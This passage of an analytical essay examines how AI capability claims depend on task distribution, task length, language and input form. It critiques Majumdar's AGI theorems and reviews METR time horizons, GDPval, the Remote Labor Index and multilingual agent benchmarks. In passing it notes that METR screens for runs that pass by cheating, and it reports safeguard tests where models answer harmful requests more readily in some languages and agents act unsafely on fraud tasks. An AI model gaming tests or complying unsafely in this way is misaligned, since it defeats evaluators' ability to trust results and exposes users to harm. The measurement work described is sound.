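Harding and Sharadin allow for this stronger kind of claim, which they call deployment-specific. It requires testers to use the sort of questions the model will be given in deployment, and to vary only what users can vary, which in a web application may be just the prompt. Their example is Kevin, who has memorised which of an auctioneer's vases are genuine Ming. He has no general ability to detect forgeries, but he can do useful work for that auctioneer as long as no new vase arrives. An employer would want to know that his envelope is limited to that one collection before sending him anywhere else.

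### Writing the domain into the claim

A short formula from research on the safety of language models puts the conditions inside the claim itself:

f|A ≈ g.

Here f is the model, g is a function that does the desired job perfectly, and A is a set of inputs. The vertical bar means "restricted to". In words, the model f has capability g over the domain A. If g is addition, it applies to every pair of real numbers, but a tester might have good evidence only for pairs of whole numbers below a million. A would then be those pairs, and the claim would not cover any other inputs.

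The formula shows clearly that a claim can be true over one domain and false over a larger one, but it leaves three things to settle. The sign ≈ needs a stated tolerance, since being close to g on average is very different from being close to g every time. The set A covers only inputs, so the description of f has to include tools and repeated attempts. Finally, many jobs have no single perfect output. For example, nobody can write down the function g for a good condolence letter, though a panel of readers could agree on which letters are acceptable.

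Testers can't examine every input in A, so they sample groups of similar ones. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls these groups capability slices. The test items in a slice share conditions such as language and context, and a capability is a stable pattern of behaviour over one or more slices. A single wrong answer doesn't show that a capability is missing, because the cause may be an ambiguous question or a fault in the software that reads the answers. This is a sensible way to build up A from evidence, and it stops testers from treating a benchmark's name as the name of an ability.

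### A definition of AGI with four conditions

None of this specifies how often each kind of input occurs. Frequencies don't matter if a model succeeds throughout its domain, but they matter a great deal if it succeeds only on average. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, builds them into a definition of AGI, written

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B).

The expression means that system A counts as an AGI relative to the four items after the bar. (A now stands for the system, whereas in the previous formula it stood for the domain.)

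| Symbol | Meaning | Example for an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | The system | A model with its scaffold |
| T | The task family, the set of tasks the claim is about | Letters, summaries and spreadsheets in two languages |
| μ | The task distribution, or how often each task occurs | 95 per cent of the work in one language, 5 per cent in the other |
| Π | The performance measure, which scores the system on each task | The share of a checklist that a finished letter satisfies |
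| B | The resource budget: computing power, memory, practice examples, time and use of tools | Ten minutes and five web searches per task |

The five headings of an operating envelope fit this scheme fairly well. Tasks, languages and input conditions belong in T and μ. Tools and the time the system may take belong in B. The length of the job can be part of the task.

A system must meet nine requirements to qualify. They are breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer of learning, the ability to combine tasks, robustness, autonomy, use of tools, a realistic sense of its own chances of success, and respect for constraints. Breadth matters most for the theorems. It requires that

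P(Π ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where P is the probability for a task drawn at random from μ, θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks the system may fail. With θ = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, for example, the system must score at least 0.8 on at least 90 per cent of the work.

So the four items after the bar are not quite enough. Majumdar's full notation also includes the pass marks, the permitted failure rates and the kinds of disturbance a system must withstand, but Majumdar then omits them to keep the formula readable. They can determine the verdict as easily as μ can.

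At least one requirement also has an odd result. Tools must raise the system's average score by a fixed amount, so a system that scored full marks without tools would not qualify as an AGI.

### What Majumdar's theorems establish

Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without these conditions are "not false but undefined". Four of the results bear directly on that conclusion.

Proposition 5.1 states that, for any collection of two or more task distributions, no definition of AGI that ignores the distribution can agree with Majumdar's definition on all of them. According to the proof, the verdict must change with the distribution because a system's average score usually does. That doesn't follow, since a system might average 97 per cent on one distribution and 94 per cent on another, and pass a 90 per cent mark on both. The proposition needs the extra assumption that some system passes on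 one distribution in the collection and fails on another.

A more basic difficulty is that the definition requires μ from the start. A claim that doesn't specify μ is therefore incomplete, as "taller than" is incomplete without something to compare against. This follows from the definition, but it doesn't show that everyone who uses the term AGI must adopt that definition. Majumdar argues separately that the popular alternatives are worse. "Human-level", for instance, doesn't specify which humans, on which tasks and with which tools. I think that argument supports the conclusion better than the proposition does.

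Majumdar's follow-up to the proposition is more useful for writing an envelope because it allows a claim to specify a limited class of distributions instead of a single one. A developer who can't predict the exact mix of a customer's work could therefore promise a result for every mix within a stated range.

According to Theorem 6.1, the same system can be an AGI under one task distribution and not under another. The proof uses one task the system does well and one it does badly, puts all the weight on each in turn, and sets the pass marks between the system's scores on the two. This argument works for breadth, but it does not fully prove the claim for AGI as Majumdar defines it, because it does not cover the other requirements, such as transfer of learning.

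The breadth requirement means little unless the task distribution μ is broad. If μ contained only chess, a good chess program would pass. Stating the distribution makes a claim checkable, but readers still have to decide whether that distribution justifies the word "general".

The proof of Theorem 6.2, which is about fragility, shows something weaker than Majumdar's description of it. Majumdar describes the theorem as showing that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can overturn a claim of AGI, provided the system fails at least one task. If that were right, envelopes would be nearly useless, since no customer's work ever matches a test exactly.

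It works by mixing in a task that the system fails. Let f now be the share of work the system currently fails, and η the share of the new mix that the added task takes up. The new failure rate is

(1 − η)f + η.

The claim breaks when this exceeds the permitted rate δ, which happens when

η > (δ − f)/(1 − f).

Suppose a system is allowed to fail 10 per cent of its tasks and currently fails 4 per cent. If a task it always fails is added, the claim becomes false once that task makes up more than 0.06/0.96, or 6.25 per cent, of the work. Majumdar's proof sets the added task's share (η) above the allowed failure rate (δ), here 10 per cent, so that it works whatever the current failure rate is. A system has no margin only if it already fails at exactly the allowed rate. A related result in the paper's appendix shows only that a small shift can add a small amount of failure.

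The same reasoning also limits how much a shift can raise the failure rate. Majumdar measures a shift by total variation distance, the largest change in the share of work that any group of tasks takes up, and the failure rate can't rise by more than this distance. So in the example, no shift smaller than six percentage points can break the claim, whichever tasks become more common. A developer could publish that margin, which is far more reassuring than "arbitrarily small", but it would hold only if the tasks stayed within the family and the system did each of them as well as before.

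Theorem 6.5, on robustness, contains a similar slip. Majumdar concludes that a system fails the robustness requirement if some permitted disturbance, such as a rewording, does too much damage on any positive share of tasks. But the requirement allows that much damage on a certain share of tasks. If rewording does too much damage on 2 per cent of tasks and the allowance is 5 per cent, the system meets the requirement.

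By Theorem 6.4, the lowest weighted average a system can get on a finite list of tasks equals its score on its worst task. The average is that low when all the weight is on that task. If a system scores 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91 on three tasks, no weighting can bring its average below 0.91.

The theorem shows when a claim of AGI based on average scores holds for all distributions, though Majumdar takes it to rule out any such claim. A system that scores above the mark on every task will also score above it on every mix of tasks, so a claim about its performance needs no distribution. Majumdar grants elsewhere that such worst-case claims are well defined, but objects that adding one very hard task to the family can ruin them. He also invokes "no free lunch" results, according to which no learning method beats the others across all conceivable problems. The objection about the hard task is fair,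 but it shows only that the claim depends on which tasks are in T. The claim must therefore specify the task family, even when it needs no distribution.

An ODD works in this second way. The description of central Detroit permits light snow without saying how many days it snows, because the designers intend the vehicle to cope with all of them. Car makers may need to know how often it snows to plan their business, but a passenger can use the ODD without that information.

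Majumdar also argues, in Theorem 7.1, that no computer program could correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI from its description. The argument rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns programs that may run forever. Majumdar's systems have fixed budgets, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies to them. With a short list of tasks and strict time limits, a tester could run the system on each task. Even if the theorem does apply, a buyer wants to know about one particular system, which is a much easier problem than judging every possible one.

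### A model that works in two languages

The dependence on μ is easier to judge with ordinary numbers. Imagine a model that completes 98 per cent of office tasks in one language and 60 per cent in another. (The figures are invented, although real models do show gaps between languages.) If p is the share of work in the first language, the overall success rate is

0.98p + 0.60(1 − p).

| Share of work in the first language | Overall success rate |
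|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 96.1 per cent |
| 79 per cent | About 90 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 79 per cent |

A developer whose test set is 95 per cent in the first language can truthfully claim a success rate of over 90 per cent. The claim becomes false once that language falls below about 79 per cent of use. The same model would fail at more than one task in five for a firm that divides its work equally between the two languages.

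The claim still holds under fairly large changes in the language mix. Starting from the 95/5 mix, the second language's share has to rise by about 16 percentage points before the claim fails. Theorem 6.2 might suggest that a smaller change would be enough, but its proof adds a task that the model always fails, whereas here the model gets most of its second-language tasks right.

The mix can also change which model looks better. Suppose a rival completes 92 per cent of tasks in the first language and 88 per cent in the second. It scores 91.8 per cent on the 95/5 mix, which is below the other model's score, and 90 per cent on the equal mix, which is well above it. The ranking switches when the first language makes up about 82 per cent of the work, so even a careful customer who compares only the two headline scores could buy the wrong model.

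The developer could fix the claim by stating the range of mixes for which it holds, such as "over 90 per cent, if at least four-fifths of the work is in the first language". It would be better to publish both success rates, because customers know their own work better than any developer does and could use the two rates to calculate the result for their mix.

Separate rates don't fully solve the problem, because each is still an average. The 98 per cent may combine near-perfect results on letters with less reliable results on contracts, and the results on contracts may vary with length. The work could be divided further, but it is reasonable to stop once another division wouldn't change what a customer decides to do.

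## How much does success depend on the kind and length of task?

The figures in the language example were made up, but testers have measured how success varies with the length and kind of task. Most of the evidence on length comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. News stories often cite this number, usually without mentioning the 50% success rate.

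### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation now applies it. There are four steps:

1. Time skilled people on each task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. Some tasks have no reliable times, so METR uses estimates for those.
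2. Run the model. METR puts it in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and checks for runs that passed by cheating.
3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones.
4. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. For any other success rate p, the matching task length is

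t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/k).

OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong (tdo, 2025). These figures imply that k is about 0.81, and the formula then gives the other rows of this table.

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 hours 17 minutes |
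| 80 per cent | 25 minutes |
| 90 per cent | About 9 minutes |
| 99 per cent | About 30 seconds |

A customer who wants this model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent, has to give it tasks less than a fifth as long. The last row is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

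The 50 per cent figure is also an average over two-hour tasks, and the model's chance of success varies widely among them. On software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a developer could say what the reliable third had in common, that would be more useful to customers than the horizon.

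The curve is based on the simplification that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon is also less certain than it looks, because if tasks of 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard, a small error in the success rate could change the horizon a lot.

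The times people took to complete the tasks add more uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's trend is therefore more robust than its estimate for any single model, which is the figure an operating envelope would need.

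### Twenty-seven hours of what?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

METR needed harder tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. The set METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 took a person eight hours or more. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set.

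The 27-hour horizon is for a 50 per cent success rate. If success fell with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the horizon for 80 per cent success would be about five hours. This is only an illustration, since success may fall at a different rate for newer models.

METR is open about what its time horizons leave out:

- The number does not measure how long a model can work alone. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.
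- The people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer or new employee would be. Somebody who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.
- The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
- They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that software can check. Most jobs also involve other people and aims that are harder to score.
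- A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a manager could divide them among a thousand workers.

With these notes, METR's time horizon comes closer than any of the AGI frameworks to a capability claim with an operating envelope. It specifies a task family, a length and a success rate, but few people who cite the "27 hours" figure include the notes.

The fourth item probably matters most to an employer. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic checks. A program can pass all its tests and still need changes before a colleague would accept it.

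The November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These two assessments are consistent only if a model can clear the bar without producing designs that METR finds useful.

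### The same models on other work

Horizons differ much more between kinds of work than from one good model to the next. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to benchmarks outside its own set. Models at the time had horizons of roughly an hour or more in several fields, including software and competition mathematics. Their horizon for operating a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, was around a hundred times shorter. Horizons were growing exponentially in other fields too, but from very different starting points. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, so one model might manage a day's work of one kind and a minute's work of another.

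Part of the reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This is easiest when software can check the answer at once, as it can for much of programming and mathematics. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in those two fields, but cautioned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check. Benchmarks also favour tasks with easily checked answers, so a time horizon measured on them is likely to overstate the length of task a model can complete in other kinds of work.

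Success rates vary widely between tasks, even within one company's research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its agents on the company's own work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75 per cent of the time on complex programming for inference (running a finished model). A buyer might easily have assumed that one success rate covered all of these tasks, since they are all technical work at an AI laboratory.

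Two months earlier, OpenAI had made a claim about the same sort of work. *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a much better claim than "Welcome to the AGI era" because it specifies the kind of task, its length and the amount of supervision, but it gives no success rate. A reader could take it to mean that the system usually finishes a three-day task, which is hard to reconcile with a 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The claim and the figure don't strictly conflict, because the figure is for agents working without help, and "can" requires only that the system sometimes succeeds.

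In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80 per cent success, METR-style benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's, for matching models. The benchmark horizons were themselves estimated from the models' scores on a general index, so the exact multiples are unreliable.

One objection to Naam's comparison is that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, for a person as well as a model. This could matter a lot when the required success rate is high. If 15 per cent of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. If more than 20 per cent were impossible, no model could reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks. METR's tasks are cleaner, so some of the gap is probably due to the state of the tasks rather than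 the models' ability. That part of the gap would still affect an employer whose own tasks are in the same state.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks try to measure paid work directly, and they give very different impressions of the same models.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks include writing a legal brief and preparing a spreadsheet. Experienced professionals wrote them, and others from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71 per cent of comparisons. The benchmark covers only work done on a computer. It also gives the model all its instructions at once, so it leaves out jobs in which a worker has to find out what the client wants or revise a draft after comments.

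Mazeika (2025) introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests models on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth about $200, according to Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety. Human judges compare the model's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the model does at least as well as the professional.

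When the index came out, the best system scored 2.5 per cent, and GPT-5.2 later got the same score. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 15.8 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. Better scaffolds account for some of the rise. United Nations University notes that the index leaves out customer service, project management and anything else that needs live contact with people, so a score of 15.8 per cent does not mean that a model can do 15.8 per cent of remote work.

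So GPT-5.2 looked close to an expert on one benchmark and almost useless on the other. Task length is unlikely to be the main reason, because GDPval's tasks can also take a professional many hours. The instructions may be part of the reason. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, which compares the two benchmarks, observes that models performed nearly as well as people on self-contained tasks with highly detailed prompts and several reference files, but not when the instructions specified less.

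The kind of product a task calls for probably matters at least as much as the task's length. Most office work produces text, tables or slides, which an AI model can create by writing text or code. Many freelance projects produce a 3D model or a film, which requires the worker to open the right application, look at the result and correct it.

The Center for AI Safety describes a client who wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. In another project, a client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5 did much better than earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were still below professional standard. A client would have rejected both pieces of work, even though a partial score would have given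 both models some credit.

The index also shows that a length limit doesn't suit every kind of work. Models did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, and if anything succeeded slightly more often. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons describe coding well but this mix of work poorly. The models it tested could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but a model may take only minutes to make digital art that takes a person hours.

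Success may still fall with length within each trade, even though that result, which pools all the trades, shows no such pattern. The models also passed so few projects that a trend would be hard to see. Even so, a buyer could not safely apply a limit of "up to 27 hours" from software to animation. An envelope would need a separate length limit for each kind of work, and for some kinds length might be the wrong thing to limit.

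### How quickly an envelope goes out of date

A sceptic could accept all this and still think envelopes are a waste of effort, because models' weak spots are disappearing so fast. Suppose a developer writes "software tasks of up to four hours" when no model can handle longer ones. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models will manage tasks of about 40 hours a year later. Anyone still relying on the old figure would then avoid giving models a lot of work they could do.

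There is good evidence of fast improvement in places where models were weak:

- The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in under eight months.
- Models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty in six months, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
- A researcher at Epoch AI tried in February to hand over parts of his job to AI, and it failed every task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models a broader set of the organisation's tasks, including graphic design and research planning. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65 per cent.

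The last comparison is the weakest of the three, because the tasks and the scoring both changed. The 65 per cent is also an average score on a marking scheme, not the share of jobs the models finished. A person may still need to redo a research plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements.

The newest results show that performance is still very uneven across tasks, even at a higher level. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published in December, tested 13 leading models on 45 tasks from AI research. Each task starts with a working solution, and a model's score is the share of the gap it closes between that solution's score and the best possible score. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7 per cent of the gap on average. On tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, no system averaged more than 6.2 per cent.

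Some of that difference may come from the scoring scale. A perfect score on a task can require zero loss, meaning no prediction errors, which no model could achieve on ordinary text. A low percentage could be a respectable result on a pre-training task. Even so, a general claim that GPT-6.2 Astra "does AI research" would hide differences that matter to anyone planning to use it for that.

The sceptic's argument also confuses progress from one model to the next with change in a single model. The 3.6-month doubling describes the best models available at each date. A single model's abilities stay roughly the same after release unless the developer alters it or somebody builds a better scaffold. An envelope for Fable 5 therefore doesn't become false when Fable 5.2 comes out, just as a map of Waymo's service area in a given month stays correct for that month after the company expands. The new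 model needs its own envelope, and a customer has to check that the envelope and the model have the same version number.

Writing next year's expected progress into the envelope would save work, but it would be risky. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already seemed much too low, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. But the margin of error on that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR measured it on harder tasks, so the two are not strictly comparable.

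Regular retesting is safer and seems practical for software. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, which is short compared with 3.6 months, though it lacks the capacity to test every release. Testing takes longer for work that only people can judge.

The Center for AI Safety tried to speed up its index with an automated judge, which it had adjusted to agree with human judges on earlier models. The automated judge ranked newer models correctly but scored them far too high, giving GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent when human judges gave it 6.25 per cent. A developer who used the automated judge to update an envelope would have claimed nearly three times the success rate that clients could expect.

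## How much does success depend on language and the form of the input?

Most people who test AI models write the tasks in careful English, but customers write in many languages, make typing errors and attach long documents. These conditions belong in an operating envelope only if they change how often a model succeeds. Experiments from 2026 show that they do, although faults in the tests caused some of the measured gaps.

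### Agents in 23 languages

The broadest comparison covers agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a job in several steps. In *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 699 tasks, such as planning a trip or dealing with a customer, in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by resource level, which is roughly how much text exists to train models on. The high-resource group includes English, Chinese and Arabic, and the low-resource group includes Khmer, Kazakh and Tamil. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on a single attempt.

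| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 |

The models lose between about an eighth and about a fifth of their successes from the first column to the last. That loss matters to a Khmer speaker, but it is much smaller than the drop from 98 to 60 per cent in the earlier invented two-language example.

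The success rates leave out two other problems. Agents sometimes slipped into another language, nearly always English, and the task could still count as a success. GPT-5.6 Terra kept to the user's language throughout in 99 per cent of runs in high-resource languages and 90 per cent of runs in low-resource ones. Low-resource languages also took more input tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text), 1.7 to 2.1 times as many as English on one set of tasks that included food delivery and travel. A firm that pays by the token would therefore pay more to use agents in low-resource languages, where they also fail more often.

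### Lost ability or faulty translation?

A model may do worse in Hindi because it is worse at Hindi or because the test was translated badly. Researchers at Meta tried to separate these causes in *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026). They gave seven models tasks on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and contacts, in English and ten other languages. Each model had three attempts at each task.

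Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 82.7 per cent of tasks in English and on an average of 73.6 per cent in the other languages. Japanese was lowest, at about 69 per cent. The gap between English and the average of the other languages grows from 9 points to 14 if only one attempt counts, and to 17.5 if the model has to succeed all three times. On a single attempt, the model succeeded about 71 per cent of the time in English and 53 per cent in Japanese. Customers usually want a job done the first time, so an operating envelope should use the single-attempt figures.

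To explain the gap, Caciolai and colleagues had an AI system compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task. It attributed 55 per cent of Claude's gap to the model, 35 per cent to translation and 10 per cent to faulty marking. Five people checked 140 of these judgements and agreed with 91 per cent. By that split, about 8 points of the 14-point gap come from lost ability, 5 from bad translation and 1 from bad marking.

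The model's share of errors may be a little too high. The marking software fails a run if the agent takes more actions than expected, even if the agent only corrected its own mistake and finished with the right result, and these runs count as the model's errors.

Some of the translation share, however, reflects a difficulty that real users would also meet. In one task, a user with two American contacts asked the agent to "Delete my contact from the US". In English, the singular "contact" alerted the agent to the problem, and it asked which one to delete. Nouns in Japanese, Mandarin and Indonesian don't have to be marked as singular or plural, and in those languages the agent deleted both contacts. The study counts this as a translation defect, but a Japanese speaker could easily write the same sentence.

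Other faults arise only in tests. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, found that machine translation had turned one question's answer, CUB (the Olympic code for Cuba), into the Arabic for "lion cub". They had linguists repair 165 machine-translated tasks in each of five languages and ran three models on both versions. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 79.4 per cent in English.

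| Language | Machine translation | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| German | 49.7 | 66.7 |
| Portuguese | 49.1 | 63.0 |
| Hindi | 29.7 | 62.4 |
| Korean | 33.3 | 58.8 |
| Arabic | 32.1 | 49.1 |

Repairing the machine translations removed about two-thirds of the gap between Hindi and English, but only about a third of the gap between Arabic and English. Kim and colleagues work for LILT, a translation company, which has an interest in showing that machine translation needs human repair. Their linguists also moved some tasks to local settings, such as replacing American highways with Korean ones, so the two versions may differ in difficulty. Even so, a developer who measured Hindi with the unrepaired test would have declared a limit caused mostly by the machine translation.

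Larger models have not removed the remaining gap. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5 and found that English's lead over the other languages grew from 8.1 points for the smallest to 12.7 for the largest. But the largest model also scored higher overall, and the lead shrank slightly as a share of the English score, from about 45 to 40 per cent. None of these language tests includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or their successors, so they don't show whether the latest models have closed the gap.

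### Safeguards are a separate measurement

A model that refuses to explain money laundering in English but explains it in Kiswahili has weaker safeguards in Kiswahili, not less ability. People cite several tests of safeguards as evidence about language, but the results of those tests should be kept separate from success rates.

An international network of national AI safety institutes has run three joint tests. According to South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, the first measured the ability of Llama 3.1 405B with mathematics, reading and general-knowledge questions. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which covered safeguards. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 received requests in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The requests involved crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model, and people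 judged whether each reply was acceptable. Results in the other languages were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of those in English, and on privacy the English results were worse than those in several other languages.

Automatic marking would have been too crude to measure that gap, because marks from an AI judge differed from the human marks on 18.9 per cent of Japanese replies and 15 per cent of Telugu ones. The models are also old. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the exercise to February 2025.

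The third test, reported in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), moved on to agents. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The stronger of two unnamed models behaved safely in 33 to 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 14 to 35 per cent. The stronger model had its best results in English, but the weaker one did not, and no language had consistently better or worse results across the different risks.

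This test's scores also mix ability with safety. An agent failed some harmless tasks if it could not use the tools, and faulty translation of the tools' code caused some of those failures. A low score in Telugu could therefore mean that the agent was unsafe or only that it had trouble using the tools.

### The same question in other words

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change a model's answer. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, produced about 20 rewordings of each problem in three benchmarks and gave them to eight fairly small models. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2 per cent when it also had to get every rewording right. In one case it correctly added up the thickness of four books, but replied that it lacked information when the same problem was worded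 as a series of questions.

The fall from 93 to 38 per cent is less severe than it sounds, because a model with an independent 95 per cent chance on each of 20 versions would get all 20 right for only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent, of problems. The measure is also very sensitive to faulty rewordings. If 2 per cent of them accidentally changed the problem, a perfect model would still be marked wrong on at least one version of about a third of the problems. Thakur and colleagues used AI models to check the rewordings and did not compare those checks with human judgement.

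Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, compared models' results on original and reworded questions. People agreed that 92 to 98 per cent of the rewordings they examined asked the same thing as the original. Across 13 models, rewording usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 94.0 to 89.7 per cent on the school mathematics problems. Results on individual questions changed more than the averages show, because answers changed in both directions. For some models, more than a fifth of questions had one result in the original wording and another in most of the rewordings.

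Newer models differ in how much rewording affects them. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Brittlebench* that the most damaging of three styles of rewording lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. However, they ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse than it was.

### Long inputs and the order of their parts

A model can take in only a certain number of tokens at once, its context window, and the same window holds different amounts of text in different languages. Caciolai and colleagues first ran the open models in their phone test with a window of about 131,000 tokens. Some models ran out of room in as many as 20 per cent of Mandarin runs, 34 per cent of Japanese runs and 44 per cent of Hindi runs. The team repeated those failed runs with a larger window, which a customer might not know to do. A declared limit in tokens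 would therefore mislead a Hindi speaker who converted it into pages at the English rate.

A larger context window lets a model take in more text, but doesn't ensure that it uses all of it. The order of the text can also matter. Thakur and colleagues found that reordering paragraphs, without changing their content, was among the changes that broke the most correct answers. They tested small models on short problems, so the result is weak evidence about how a model would handle a clause on page 300 of a contract. A firm that wants a model to read long contracts should ask for a more direct test, in which the tester places the same clause at the beginning, middle and end of a contract, and repeats this at several lengths.

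### Typing errors, clutter and missing information

Romanou and colleagues also added several kinds of noise to six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most damaging change of each kind.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, odd spacing, dropped small words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
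| Stray symbols or blank lines around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |

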